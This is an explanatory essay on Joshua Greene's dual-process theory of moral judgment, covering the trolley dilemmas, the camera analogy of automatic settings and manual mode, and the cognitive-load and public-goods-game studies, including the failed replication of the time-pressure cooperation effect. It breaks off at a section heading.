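# Joshua Greene's dual-process account of moral judgment: the automatic settings, the manual mode and the limits of the camera analogy

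## The book, the trolley cases and the basic terms

According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, people judge right and wrong using both fast automatic responses, most of them emotional, and slow deliberate reasoning. The two sometimes compete. The theory's main author is Joshua Greene, an experimental psychologist, neuroscientist and philosopher at Harvard University. He brought it to a general audience in *Moral Tribes: Emotion, Reason, and the Gap Between Us and Them* (Penguin Press, 2013), where he compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. In the book he describes how moral thinking works and also advises readers on which kind of thinking to trust for which kind of problem, though a reader can accept the description without accepting the advice.

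### What Greene asks in *Moral Tribes*

Greene starts from the tragedy of the commons, a parable by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Some herders share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets its full price at market but bears only a small part of the loss of grazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails and the herds die. Greene takes this conflict between "me" and "us" as the basic moral problem. He thinks morality evolved to solve it, through feelings such as concern, guilt, gratitude and contempt that get otherwise selfish people to cooperate.

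He then adds a sequel in which many tribes live around a large forest, each with its own way of cooperating. One tribe has split its pasture into private plots, while another holds even the herd in common. They pray to different gods and disagree about when an insult calls for revenge. A fire clears the forest, rain brings up new grass, and all the tribes move in. In his talk at the Carnegie Council, *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene identifies these new pastures with the modern world. His example is American health care. At a Republican primary debate in 2011, a moderator asked the candidate Ron Paul whether society should let an uninsured man in a coma die, and some in the audience called out that it should. Around the same time, Elizabeth Warren was telling voters that factory owners owe something back for the roads and schools that everyone paid for. Greene sees this as a disagreement between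 two groups with different terms of cooperation, each moral by its own standards, rather than a quarrel between selfish and decent people.

Greene asks how groups with different moralities can live together, and what kind of thinking suits that task. He answers that they need a metamorality, a higher-level moral system that settles disputes between their moralities, and that utilitarianism is the best candidate. His argument depends on showing that gut reactions, which serve people well inside a group, can mislead them elsewhere. To show this, he relies heavily on two imaginary cases about a trolley.

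### The switch and footbridge cases

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people and will kill them if nobody acts. You can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Is it morally permissible to throw the switch?

In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people. You are standing beside a very large stranger on a footbridge over the track, between the trolley and the five. The only way to save the five is to push the stranger off the bridge. The stranger will die, and the body will stop the trolley. Is it morally permissible to push the stranger?

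Listeners tend to look for a way out, suggesting that a body might not stop a trolley or that they could jump themselves. The Greene Lab rules out both possibilities in *How do we decide what's right or wrong?*, so the choice in each case is between one death and five. Most people still accept throwing the switch and reject the push. In *The Vexing Mental Tug-of-War Called Morality*, a magazine profile of Greene, Ohlson reports that 90 percent would throw the switch and 70 percent call pushing wrong. Because a sizeable minority disagrees about the push, researchers can compare people who give different answers to the same question.

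The puzzle comes from moral philosophy, and in particular from an argument about abortion. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, was examining a principle that Catholic writers use, on which a person may sometimes bring about a harm that he foresees but may not aim at the same harm. She described the driver of a runaway tram whose only choice is which of two narrow tracks to take. There are five workmen on the first and a single workman on the second. Beside the driver she set a judge who faces a mob with five hostages and can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would trade one life for five, yet people who tell the driver to steer towards the one man are appalled by the judge. (Foot's paper does contain a fat man, but he is stuck in the mouth of a cave.)

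Foot came to think the explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a passer-by standing next to the switch instead of the driver, who has fainted. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, as Foot's explanation seems to require, he must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it plain that he may throw it. Psychologists now use her version as the switch case. She introduces the footbridge later in the same paper and reports that everybody she had asked about the push said no. Surveys have since found less agreement than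 her informal poll, but most respondents also say no.

Thomson tested the idea that the cases differ because the pusher uses the stranger as a tool, while the person on the side track is merely in the way. She bent the side track round to rejoin the main line, so that the trolley would come round and hit the five if the one man's body did not stop it. The rescuer then needs his body, just as the pusher needs the stranger's, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. She proposed instead that the bystander may turn it because he makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and does so by a means that infringes nobody's rights. Shoving a person infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm. She offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption.

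Foot and Thomson treat these reactions as broadly sound and look for the principle that justifies them, while Greene wants to know what produces them. His 2008 essay *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* proposes what he calls a partial and purely descriptive solution: the thought of killing someone up close sets off a stronger emotional response than the thought of killing by a switch. Finding the cause of a reaction does not by itself provide a reason against it, and a principle that fits people's reactions perfectly may have played no part in producing them.

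### The ethical theories, and what Greene's labels mean

Consequentialism is the view that the moral value of an action depends, directly or indirectly, only on its consequences. Utilitarianism is its best-known version, and Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were its classic defenders. Utilitarians add that the consequences that count are the happiness and suffering of people and animals, and that everyone's count equally. Greene is a utilitarian, though he dislikes the word. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in the podcast *Joshua Greene on Morality, Psychology, and Trolley Problems*, that he would rather call himself a "deep pragmatist". He also said that a sensible utilitarian would not want people sacrificing one another for the greater good, because people are biased and overestimate their ability to predict what will happen.

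Deontology is the family of theories that put moral rules first, usually in the form of rights and duties. Immanuel Kant is its central figure, and his principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means seems to forbid the push. Deontologists care about consequences too, but they think other things also ultimately matter, so they can hold that killing one person to save several is wrong even when it would do the most good.

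Greene also uses these words in a different sense for single judgments. He calls a judgment utilitarian if it fits the greater good and deontological if it fits a right or a duty, whatever the judge's reasons. (In the 2008 essay he writes "consequentialist" where he and others often write "utilitarian".) His example is Thomson, who believes in rights that override the general good but thinks the bystander may turn the trolley. Her verdict still counts as consequentialist, because it follows directly from the simplest consequentialist principle, while a deontologist has to work hard to defend it. The reverse is true of the verdict that a surgeon must not cut up one healthy man for his organs to save five patients. Many consequentialists agree with that verdict, but they need extra argument to reach it, so it counts as deontological.

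Greene sorts judgments this way because the usual definition would make his hypothesis false before anyone ran an experiment. On that definition, a deontological judgment is one that a person makes out of respect for a moral rule, so a judgment that comes from emotion could never be deontological. He compares philosophers who insist on the definition to a village elder who refuses to believe that ice is water because his dictionary defines water as a clear, drinkable liquid. Greene suspects that deontology and consequentialism are the visible parts of two much older patterns of thinking, and that researchers should study those patterns.

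Anyone can use "deontological judgment" as shorthand for "don't push" without sharing the suspicion that Kant's philosophy is emotion in disguise. But the shorthand doesn't indicate motive. One person may approve of the push after weighing six lives impartially, while another may simply not be much troubled by the idea of shoving someone off a bridge, and both judgments count as utilitarian.

### Automatic and controlled processes

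Psychologists call a mental process automatic when it runs quickly, with little effort and without a decision to start it. A controlled process takes attention and effort and serves a goal that the person has in mind. The standard demonstration is the Stroop task, which the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. The experimenter shows the word "red" printed in green ink and asks for the colour of the ink. Practised readers cannot help reading the word, so they answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when word and ink agree. To answer "green", they have to keep the instruction in mind and override the habit of reading. That habit is useful on almost every other occasion. It is also learned, so an automatic process need not be innate.

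Greene compares the footbridge case to the mismatched word in the Stroop task. An automatic response against pushing competes with the explicit thought that five lives are more than one. In a review of the neuroscience, Greene and Young (2020) trace such competition to general-purpose systems, some of which represent the value of actions and outcomes while others guide thought and action by abstract rules and goals. Researchers have so far found no system that is specifically moral. The comparison is limited because the experimenter's instruction determines the correct answer in the Stroop task, but no instruction does so in the footbridge case.

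"Emotion" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Greene mostly means quick, automatic responses that already push a person towards or away from something, not moods. He contrasts them with neutral representations that a person can combine freely. The idea of a car is neutral because a person sometimes needs to avoid cars and sometimes to approach them. Greene does not think the line between emotion and cognition is sharp, and he agrees with David Hume that all moral judgment has some emotional component.

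Three brain regions come up repeatedly in this research:

- The **ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC)** lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Researchers usually credit it with bringing emotional signals into decisions.
- The **dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC)** lies on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. They link it to rule-following and self-control, and also to planning and working memory.
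- The **amygdala** is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe. They link it to fast emotional responses, fear among them. In a lecture that the Association for Psychological Science reported, Greene associated it with the intuitive response to how bad an action would feel.

These associations are rough because each region does many things. The VMPFC and DLPFC are both prefrontal, so the popular shorthand of "prefrontal cortex for reason, amygdala for emotion" wrongly assigns the VMPFC to reason.

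### How the theory arose

Greene encountered the problem as a high-school debater in Florida. Ohlson recounts that he was arguing from Mill's utilitarianism when an opponent asked whether a doctor may kill one person and use the organs to save five. He had no answer, lost the debate, and for a while thought that utilitarianism might be wrong. As an undergraduate, first at the University of Pennsylvania and then at Harvard, he studied philosophy and psychology, especially heuristics, the shortcuts people use to make quick decisions. He began to suspect that his recoil from the organ case was one of these shortcuts. He had this suspicion before he had any data, and he already had a side in the philosophical dispute. The experiments should be judged on their own merits, but it helps to know which answer he was hoping for.

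Greene went on to a doctorate in philosophy at Princeton, where he argued in a paper called "The Two Moralities" that Kant's theory and Mill's compete inside every person. He had no mechanism for this conflict until he read *Descartes' Error* (1994), by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in a Jerusalem hotel room on a trip for his sister's bat mitzvah.

Damasio's most famous case was Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who was 25 when an accident in 1848 drove an iron rod through his frontal lobes. Gage could still move, speak and reason, but he became unreliable and emotionally shallow. The evidence on him is thin because Damasio and his wife Hanna, a neurologist, had only his skull and old reports to work from. Living patients with similar damage provide stronger evidence. In a review chapter, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene notes that people with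 VMPFC damage usually do normally on standard tests of reasoning, including moral reasoning, yet make poor decisions in life. They also do badly at a laboratory gambling game, where bodily measures suggest that they do not generate the feelings that guide other people's choices. *Moral Tribes* (pp. 113–121) summarizes their condition as knowing but not feeling.

Greene predicted from this that such a patient would throw the switch, as most people would, but would also approve of pushing the stranger, because the patient would lack the feeling that stops other people. This idea reversed a familiar account in the history of philosophy, which puts Kant on the side of reason and traces consequentialism to Hume and Adam Smith, who based morality on sentiment. Greene proposed that emotion lay behind the verdicts that Kantians defend.

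To test the idea, he went to Jonathan Cohen, a Princeton neuroscientist who studied cognitive control, the ability to direct attention, thought and action towards a goal. Cohen used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which treats changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. They began working together around 1999, when Greene was still a graduate student (Harvard Gazette, 2007). Greene finished his doctorate in 2002 and stayed in Cohen's laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher until 2006 (Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, *Joshua Greene*). Damasio's patients had suggested what happens when the emotional response is missing, and Cohen knew how to study the controlled process that competes with it. Greene, Cohen and three colleagues scanned people who were thinking about trolley cases and similar dilemmas, and published the results in *Science* in 2001.

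## The claim: a brain like a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode

By the time he wrote *Moral Tribes*, Greene saw the conflict he had studied in a brain scanner as one instance of a general feature of human brains, not limited to morality. In chapter 5 (pp. 132–143), he explains this feature by comparing the brain to a camera.

Greene opens the chapter with a children's book about insects and spiders that he used to read to his four-year-old son. Young spiders spin perfect webs by instinct, which makes them reliable but also stops them from doing anything else. They do well only while their surroundings stay much the same. A jungle spider moved to the Arctic will die, whereas a baby born in the Amazon can grow up in the far north with the right guidance. People can live almost anywhere because they can work out what to do when no instinct helps them.

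Some cameras have both automatic settings and a manual mode. The photographer can pick "portrait", "landscape" or "action" and press a button, and the camera chooses the aperture, the sensitivity to light and everything else. The manufacturer worked out these combinations in advance for situations it expected, such as a face a few feet away in moderate indoor light. In manual mode, the photographer adjusts each setting by hand. In *The New Science of Morality*, a 2010 talk, Greene gave the example of a subject off to one side, out of focus and in low light, which needs manual mode because no manufacturer makes a preset for it.

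Greene describes the design as a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. A preset is quick and takes no skill because the manufacturer has already chosen the settings, but for the same reason it cannot adapt to situations the manufacturer did not foresee. The manual mode can in principle take any picture, but it is slow, and a user who doesn't understand the settings will make mistakes. A camera with both offers the advantages of each if its owner knows when to switch.

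In the brain, the automatic settings are gut reactions and the manual mode is deliberate reasoning. Greene links them to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He gave up part of that link in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), where he accepts that trolley dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks two distinct processes produce the competing answers.

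### What Greene means by emotion and reasoning

Greene concedes that emotion has no generally accepted definition, and that different emotions work quite differently in the brain. He keeps the word because, like "vehicle", it groups things by function. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawnmower than a sailboat, but it makes sense to class it with the sailboat because both are for transport.

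On Greene's account, emotions are automatic. You can decide to count to ten in your head, but you cannot decide to be afraid. At most you can do something that is likely to frighten you. The brain also finds the edges of objects and merges the images from two eyes automatically, but these processes do not push anybody to act. Fear readies the body to run or fight, and it widens the eyes, which enlarges the field of view. Greene therefore describes emotions as "automatic processes that tell us what to do". Moods fit this description less neatly, and he treats them as turning some settings up and others down. Sadness, for example, is not in itself an urge to sell things, but in an experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, people who had watched a sad film scene were more willing than others to sell something they had recently acquired.

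Greene defines reasoning, as it applies to decisions, as the conscious application of a decision rule. The instruction in the Stroop task is a simple example of such a rule. He chose this definition as a middle course between a much broader one, which would count the visual system as reasoning when it identifies a bird by its feathers and beak, and a much narrower one, which would admit only formal logic. People who reason in this sense know which rule they are applying and why, while people who act on a feeling may know neither.

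The definition does not specify which rule a person applies, so someone who consciously follows "never use a person merely as a means" is reasoning just as much as someone who follows "save the most lives".

Greene's account also doesn't make reasoning independent of feeling. He agrees with Hume that reason has no goals of its own, since a rule about saving lives will move only a person who cares whether people live. On this view, reasoning lets a calm concern override a strong momentary impulse. His contrast between emotion and reason is less stark than the camera suggests, because the manual mode needs some emotional input before it can recommend anything.

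### Where good presets come from

A preset can be only as good as the experience that shaped it. Greene names three ways experience can shape the brain's automatic settings, and each involves trial and error by someone.

The first is genetic. An animal may be born afraid of its predators because others of its species that lacked the fear died before they could breed. The second is cultural. Greene asked his audience in 2010 how many had ever had a run-in with Nazis or the Ku Klux Klan. No hands went up, but he was confident that a picture of a swastika or of men in pointed white hoods would give many of them a flash of bad feeling. Evolution cannot have prepared them for the Klan and they had never met it, so they must have learned the reaction from other people. The third is personal experience, as when a child touches a hot stove and doesn't do it again.

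A learner driver has none of these to draw on. Cars are too recent for natural selection to have produced an instinct for driving. Teenagers grow up around driving, but that familiarity does not enable them to drive safely. New drivers also lack personal experience. They have to think about every mirror and pedal, which relies heavily on the DLPFC. Anyone who tried to drive on "autopilot" the first time would crash.

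The example also shows how the two modes work together over time. After a few years, the same person can drive home while thinking about dinner, because practice has turned laborious reasoning into an automatic setting.

### The trolley cases, step by step

Anyone who understands the switch and footbridge cases can apply the rule "Do whatever will produce the most good", as Greene words it, and the rule favours acting in both. He thinks people always have this rule consciously in mind. He writes on page 128 of *Moral Tribes* that in all his years of asking about trolleys, he has never met anyone who hadn't thought of saving more lives.

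The footbridge case adds a second process. The thought of shoving a man to his death sets off a negative emotional response, which Greene compares to an alarm bell and associates with the amygdala. The VMPFC then combines that signal with the person's other considerations to reach an overall decision. The alarm responds largely to personal force, meaning harm that a person does by the direct force of his or her own muscles. Throwing a switch involves no such force, so it sets off little or no alarm, even though the man on the side track also dies. With little to oppose the rule, most people approve of throwing the switch.

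In the footbridge case, the rule supports pushing the man, but for most people the alarm prevails and they judge pushing wrong. They often have trouble explaining why. Some say that pushing is murder, though they have just approved of running a man over with a trolley. For a minority, the rule prevails. Greene thinks this takes extra cognitive control when the alarm is strong, as mismatched words do in the Stroop task.

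Gut reactions sometimes favour the greater good, so the theory does not assign one kind of verdict to each mode. Greene borrows a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save the child but will ruin an expensive suit. Almost everyone feels, without needing to calculate, that they should wade in, and the utilitarian rule supports the same choice.

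Reasoning can also lead to a deontological verdict. Greene, Katherine Ransohoff and Daniel Wikler gave doctors and public health professionals trolley dilemmas and more realistic healthcare dilemmas, and invited comments. One doctor wrote that making a life-or-death decision for people who can decide for themselves is a gross violation of moral principles. A person could apply this explicit rule with little emotion.

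In his 2010 talk, Greene granted that the Kantian tradition is manual-mode thinking, but he called it reasoning that serves to justify intuitions people already have. He may be right about many Kantians, but this is a further claim about where their principles come from, and it needs its own evidence. The camera comparison neither supports nor undermines that claim, because a photographer can use manual mode to reproduce what the portrait setting would have done or to do something else.

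The theory claims that in cases like the footbridge, the objection typically begins with the alarm and the approval typically begins with the rule. To test this, a researcher has to interfere with one process and see whether answers shift as predicted. Weakening the alarm should produce more approval of the push, and keeping the manual mode busy should produce less.

### Cake, fruit salad and seven digits

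Greene illustrates the effect of a busy manual mode with an experiment about snacks. Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), in *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, told 165 students that they were taking part in a study of memory. Each student saw a number with either two or seven digits and walked towards a second room to recall it. On the way, they stopped at a cart and chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Psychologists call the second task, remembering the number, cognitive load because it ties up the attention that deliberate thought requires.

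Of the students holding seven digits in mind, 63 percent chose the cake, compared with 41 percent of those holding two. Greene reports this 22-point gap as the first group being about 50 percent more likely to choose cake. The two groups rated the pull of the cake almost equally, at 4.28 and 4.15 on a seven-point scale. But the students with seven digits reported fewer thoughts about the choice and said their feelings had played a larger part in it. The memory load apparently weakened their resistance to the craving without changing the craving itself, as Greene's account would predict.

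The memory load made students more likely to choose the cake, but it did not determine their choice. More than a third of those with seven digits still took the fruit, and 41 percent of those with two digits took the cake. Each student felt a pull and had a reason to resist it, as people do in the footbridge case.

The effect was also narrower than the summary suggests, since it appeared only when the real snacks were on the cart. When other students chose from photographs, about the same share picked the cake whether they had seven digits (42 percent) or two (45 percent). A temptation on paper seems weaker than one within reach, which is a reason for caution about the parallel, because every trolley dilemma is on paper.

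In a second experiment with 69 students, Shiv and Fedorikhin found the effect only among people who described themselves as impulsive, careless and easily tempted. In that group 84 percent took the cake under the heavier load and 40 percent under the lighter one. Among the rest the figures were 38 and 37 percent. (In his 2010 talk Greene remembered the susceptible people as dieters, but the scale measured impulsiveness.)

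These are small groups, and the main difference in the first experiment was only just statistically significant. Later studies of load have given mixed results. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, list several that failed to find people more impatient under load. They also repeated an influential experiment by the economists Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi, in which 198 participants had to remember either one digit or eight while making choices about money. As in the original, remembering eight digits made participants worse at arithmetic. But it did not reliably change their willingness to take risks or to wait for a larger sum, and the original had found effects on both. The cake study clearly illustrates how two processes might compete, but it is much weaker evidence that a busy mind generally gives in to impulse.

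Greene also uses examples from outside morality. Sam McClure and colleagues scanned people choosing between, for instance, two dollars now and three dollars next week. The prospect of an immediate reward raised activity in regions including the VMPFC. Every choice raised activity in the DLPFC, which was relatively more active when people held out for the larger sum. Greene compares this with pushing the stranger, since in each case a person uses the DLPFC to pursue a greater good against an emotional pull. He acknowledges that the pull is selfish in the money choice and a moral concern for somebody else in the case of the stranger.

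Most people would agree that a dieter should resist the cake, but the moral dispute is about whether anyone should resist the reluctance to push a man to his death. Even choosing the cake may not have been a mistake. Greene writes that most of these people will later wish they had eaten the fruit salad. In a follow-up, however, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked students who had chosen under load whether they wanted to change their minds, and about 90 percent of those who took the cake said no. They answered immediately after choosing, so they may have felt differently later.

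### When to trust the presets

Greene says that the automatic settings usually serve us well, and that troublesome impulses like those in the examples so far are the exception. Even the craving for cake was useful in the environment where it evolved. Almost any animal does well to eat rich food as soon as it finds some, because one that stops to weigh the pros and cons will miss the chance to eat. The craving becomes a problem for people who have more food than they need.

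He gives two examples of automatic settings that are very smart. Paul Whalen and colleagues found that the amygdala can respond to a frightened face shown for only 17 thousandths of a second. It picks up the enlarged whites of the eyes without analysing the whole face. The other example is the gambling game on which patients with VMPFC damage do badly. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer large wins and even larger losses. Healthy players' palms start to sweat as they reach for the bad decks, before they are consciously aware that anything is wrong.

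Greene therefore rejects the view, which he says many people attribute to him, that the manual mode is good and the automatic settings are bad. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) told a scientific meeting that good moral judgment in the real world requires both. He uses the camera analogy to advise that we should mostly trust our reactions where genes, culture or personal experience have had a chance to shape them, and reason where none of the three has.

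Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if we lack adequate experience of any of these kinds, even if it is in the news every day. His example is global warming, which no culture has learned to deal with by trial and error because humanity is facing it for the first time. He expects such problems to come mainly from new technology and from contact between groups with different moral intuitions. He says it would be "a kind of cognitive miracle" if our instincts got them right. He therefore advises relying on feeling for most everyday conflicts between selfishness and the good of the group, and reasoning about conflicts between groups.

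The analogy gives a good reason to doubt a gut reaction to a truly new problem, but less reason to expect deliberate thought to do well there. A learner driver who concentrates is safer than one who doesn't, but still drives poorly, and a novice using a camera's manual mode may take a worse picture than the portrait setting would have. Greene admits that people make mistakes in manual mode. He needs a further argument about which rule to apply to show that they should reason in a utilitarian way about unfamiliar problems.

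Following the advice also takes a skill that a camera doesn't need, because the photographer chooses the mode for it. Greene lists three requirements for "getting smart": good instincts, the ability to work through new problems deliberately, and a sense of when to use each. People can override an automatic setting only if they notice the chance to do so and want to take it, and the students who walked up to the cart while trying to remember seven digits would have had trouble noticing.

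## Evolution and cooperation games: morality within groups and between them

Greene's advice to rely on feeling in everyday life and to reason about conflicts between groups depends on his account of what moral feelings are for. If they evolved to keep selfishness in check among people who live together, and if each group's feelings have been shaped by its own way of life, then the feelings that help people cooperate within a group will lead to conflict when groups meet, and something other than intuition has to settle it.

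Researchers can test parts of this argument. If people's first impulse is to cooperate, hurrying them should make them more generous. If reasoning eases conflict between groups, people who reason more, or better, should be less divided.

### Two tragedies

Greene calls the conflict between selfishness and the good of the group "Me against Us", and he uses Hardin's overgrazed pasture as a model of it. In his Carnegie Council talk, he points out that the herders' interests only partly overlap. They wouldn't need morality if they all wanted the same thing, and they would have no reason to cooperate if each could gain only what another lost.

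The obvious remedy is to limit herd sizes, but herders who agree on this can still disagree about whether a big family should get more sheep than a small one, whether a herder may defend his animals with an assault weapon, and whether everyone should share the cost when a sheep falls sick. A tribe that has lived together for generations has its own answers, and its members feel that these are simply matters of right and wrong.

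Each tribe in Greene's parable arrives at the new pasture already knowing how to cooperate and how to deal with its own cheats. But members of one tribe may look like cheats by another tribe's rules. Greene calls the result the tragedy of commonsense morality, and the conflict behind it "Us against Them". In his 2010 talk, he described human psychology as designed mainly for getting along within one's own group and for dealing "either nicely or nastily" with other groups.

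### The public goods game

Economists have a laboratory version of the commons called the public goods game. Four players each receive 10 units of money, decide how much to put into a common pot, and keep the rest. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each gave.

If all four give everything, the pot holds 40, the experimenter doubles it to 80, and each player ends with 20. If nobody gives, each ends with the original 10. If three give everything and one keeps everything, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15. The three givers end with 15, while the free rider ends with 25 because he also kept his original 10.

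Let *c* be what one player gives and *G* the total that the other three give. The player ends with

10 − *c* + 2(*G* + *c*)/4 = 10 + *G*/2 − *c*/2.

So for every unit a player gives, that player loses half a unit, however much the others give, and each of the other three gains half a unit. A selfish player who understands the rules gives nothing. Four such players end with 10 units each, half of what each would have if all four gave everything.

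In Greene's account, moral emotions make giving attractive even though a player would earn more by keeping her money, because if she keeps it she may feel guilty and can expect the other players to scorn her.

These emotions do not work the same way everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a longer version of the game in cities around the world. The same players met over many rounds, and after each round a player could pay one dollar to take three from another. Greene told his Carnegie Council audience that players in Boston, Copenhagen and St. Gallen gave generously throughout. In Seoul, contributions started in the middle and rose to Copenhagen's level as players punished those who held back. In Muscat and Athens, contributions started low and stayed low.

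Herrmann's team was surprised to find that giving was low in some cities because some players paid to punish people who had contributed. These players told the researchers that they disliked the whole game and wanted nothing to do with its do-gooders. Greene suggests that people in some cultures see cooperation as part of personal relationships, so cooperating with strangers in a laboratory seems odd to them. Players also earned more in places where surveys found strong disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging on public transport.

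Players in every city faced the same rules, and the researchers checked that the players understood them, so the differences most likely come from culture and experience. This is good evidence for Greene's claim that groups cooperate in different ways. The games don't show what happens when two such groups meet, because the players in each game came from the same place.

### Is generosity the first impulse?

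If gut reactions solve the problem of Me against Us, people who decide quickly should give more than people who have time to calculate. David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (*Nature*, 2012). In two of their experiments, one online and one with college students in a laboratory, they told some players of a public goods game to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. The players who decided quickly gave more.

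Rand and his colleagues explained the result with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life people usually meet the same partners again and have reputations to protect, so cooperation tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. They carry the habit into the laboratory, where they play once with strangers who cannot reward or punish them. With time to think, some notice that they will earn more by keeping the money. The hypothesis doesn't imply that people are good by nature. Greene says that people are born with the capacity to cooperate in this way, and that those who distrust the people around them do not show the effect.

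One weakness in the evidence was that the researchers excluded the hurried players who missed the ten-second deadline, about half of the group. In the laboratory experiment, the remaining hurried players gave 15.3 percentage points more of their stake than the players who had waited. With everyone included, the difference fell to 8.6 points, and the margin of error ran from −1.8 to 19.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 students at 21 laboratories in 12 countries. Rand advised on the protocol, and each laboratory registered its plan in advance. Each player started with four dollars, so the payoffs kept the proportions of the example above. Everybody ended with eight dollars if all gave, while a lone free rider ended with ten and the others with six.

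When all players were included, the hurried players gave 0.37 percentage points less than the delayed ones, with a margin of error from −2.6 to 1.9. The results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues left out the players who had missed their time limits, as the original researchers had, the hurried players gave 10.4 points more.

Leaving people out can produce such a gap even when time pressure has no effect. Suppose half of all players are quick by temperament and give 80 percent of their stake, the other half are slow and give 50 percent, and the clock changes nobody's decision. The hurried group and the group told to wait then both average 65 percent. If the researcher removes everyone in the hurried group who missed the deadline, only the quick players remain there, and they average 80 percent. Almost everyone in the other group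 manages to wait, so its average stays at 65 percent, and the researcher finds a difference of 15 points. Something like this could easily have happened in the real experiment, where only 34 percent of the hurried players met their deadline and over 92 percent of the others managed to wait.

Counting everybody can also mislead, because it can understate the effect of a treatment that many people did not fully receive. But the instruction did make people faster. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried players took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and delayed players between 22 and 34. In the Indian laboratory, 8 of 88 hurried players met the deadline. If ten seconds of thought reliably made people greedier, some sign of it should have appeared. Bouwmeester and colleagues also found no reliable sign that the effect depended on how much people trusted others.

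More than a third of the players failed the comprehension questions, and someone who gives believing it will make him richer isn't being generous. Excluding those players did not change the main result.

Other researchers have hurried or distracted players in different ways, and some have asked them to go with their feelings. Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, combined 91 experiments on games in which keeping the money always pays the individual best. Counting everyone assigned to a condition, he found that cooperation was 3.1 percentage points higher when experimenters encouraged intuition. The effect was much larger in experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Without those experiments, it shrank to 1.6 points, or 16 cents in a game with ten dollars at stake, but was still statistically significant.

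The emotion experiments can reasonably be set aside. In *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of this research, Capraro (2019) warns that explicit instructions to use intuition or reason may lead people to do what they think an intuitive or a reasonable person would do. A person told to "rely on emotion" may well conclude that the experimenter wants kindness. Capraro also doubts that a decision made after five or ten seconds is intuitive, since players can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions.

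The average may also hide opposite tendencies. In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues separated people who generally care about others' payoffs from people who mostly care about their own. Quicker decisions went with more cooperation in the first group and less in the second. This evidence suggests that fast choices reflect what a person already leans towards.

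In a later meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2023) concluded that intuition favours habits of self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they might be harmed themselves), and dislike having less than others. This dislike could discourage giving in a public goods game, since a player who gives while another holds back ends up with less.

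The evidence for a general cooperative reflex is thin, and the strongest version of the original claim hasn't held up. Greene can still say that people cooperate far more than selfishness predicts. In the 21-laboratory study, hurried players gave strangers an average of 44 to 86 percent of their stake, depending on the laboratory, in an anonymous game played once. But people who had time to think gave about as much, so the study doesn't support the idea that this generosity comes from the automatic settings in particular.

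### How much of the evolutionary story is conjecture?

Even a clear result from the time-pressure experiments would have been weak evidence about evolution. The social heuristics hypothesis concerns habits that people learn during their own lives. Players in a laboratory have had two decades or more of parenting, schooling and laws, and experimenters cannot remove those influences to isolate the effects of natural selection.

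Biologists have worked out several ways cooperation could have evolved. It can spread when people help their relatives, when partners meet again and repay each other, when a good reputation attracts help, or when cooperative groups outcompete others. These models show that generous individuals can evolve despite selfish competition, but not which routes human ancestors took or how much each contributed. Emotions such as guilt and gratitude don't fossilize, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as comparisons with other primates, the behaviour of young children and studies of present-day societies.

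Greene argues in *Moral Tribes* that moral emotions evolved for cooperation within groups and not with everybody, because natural selection favours cooperation only where it gives the cooperators an advantage over somebody else. This claim is less secure than the claim that moral emotions evolved for cooperation at all. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A band that traded with its neighbours or married into them might also have had an advantage, and natural selection could then have favoured feelings that smooth dealings with outsiders.

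Loyalty to one's own group doesn't require hostility to another, although experiments can easily fail to distinguish the two. In some games a player can help his own side only by hurting the other. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes a design for a study of American political camps in which a player can give either to a fund that benefits his own group at no cost to the other side or to one that helps his group at the other's expense. Only a game with such a choice can separate people who want to help their own side from people who also want the other side to lose.

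How much this matters depends on which of Greene's claims is in question. His practical worry requires only that groups now have conflicting gut reactions, and Herrmann's results from different cities are evidence of that, whatever the origin of the conflict. But Greene also claims that gut reactions are untrustworthy between groups because they evolved for another purpose, and that claim requires the evolutionary history to be true.

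### Does deliberation help between groups?

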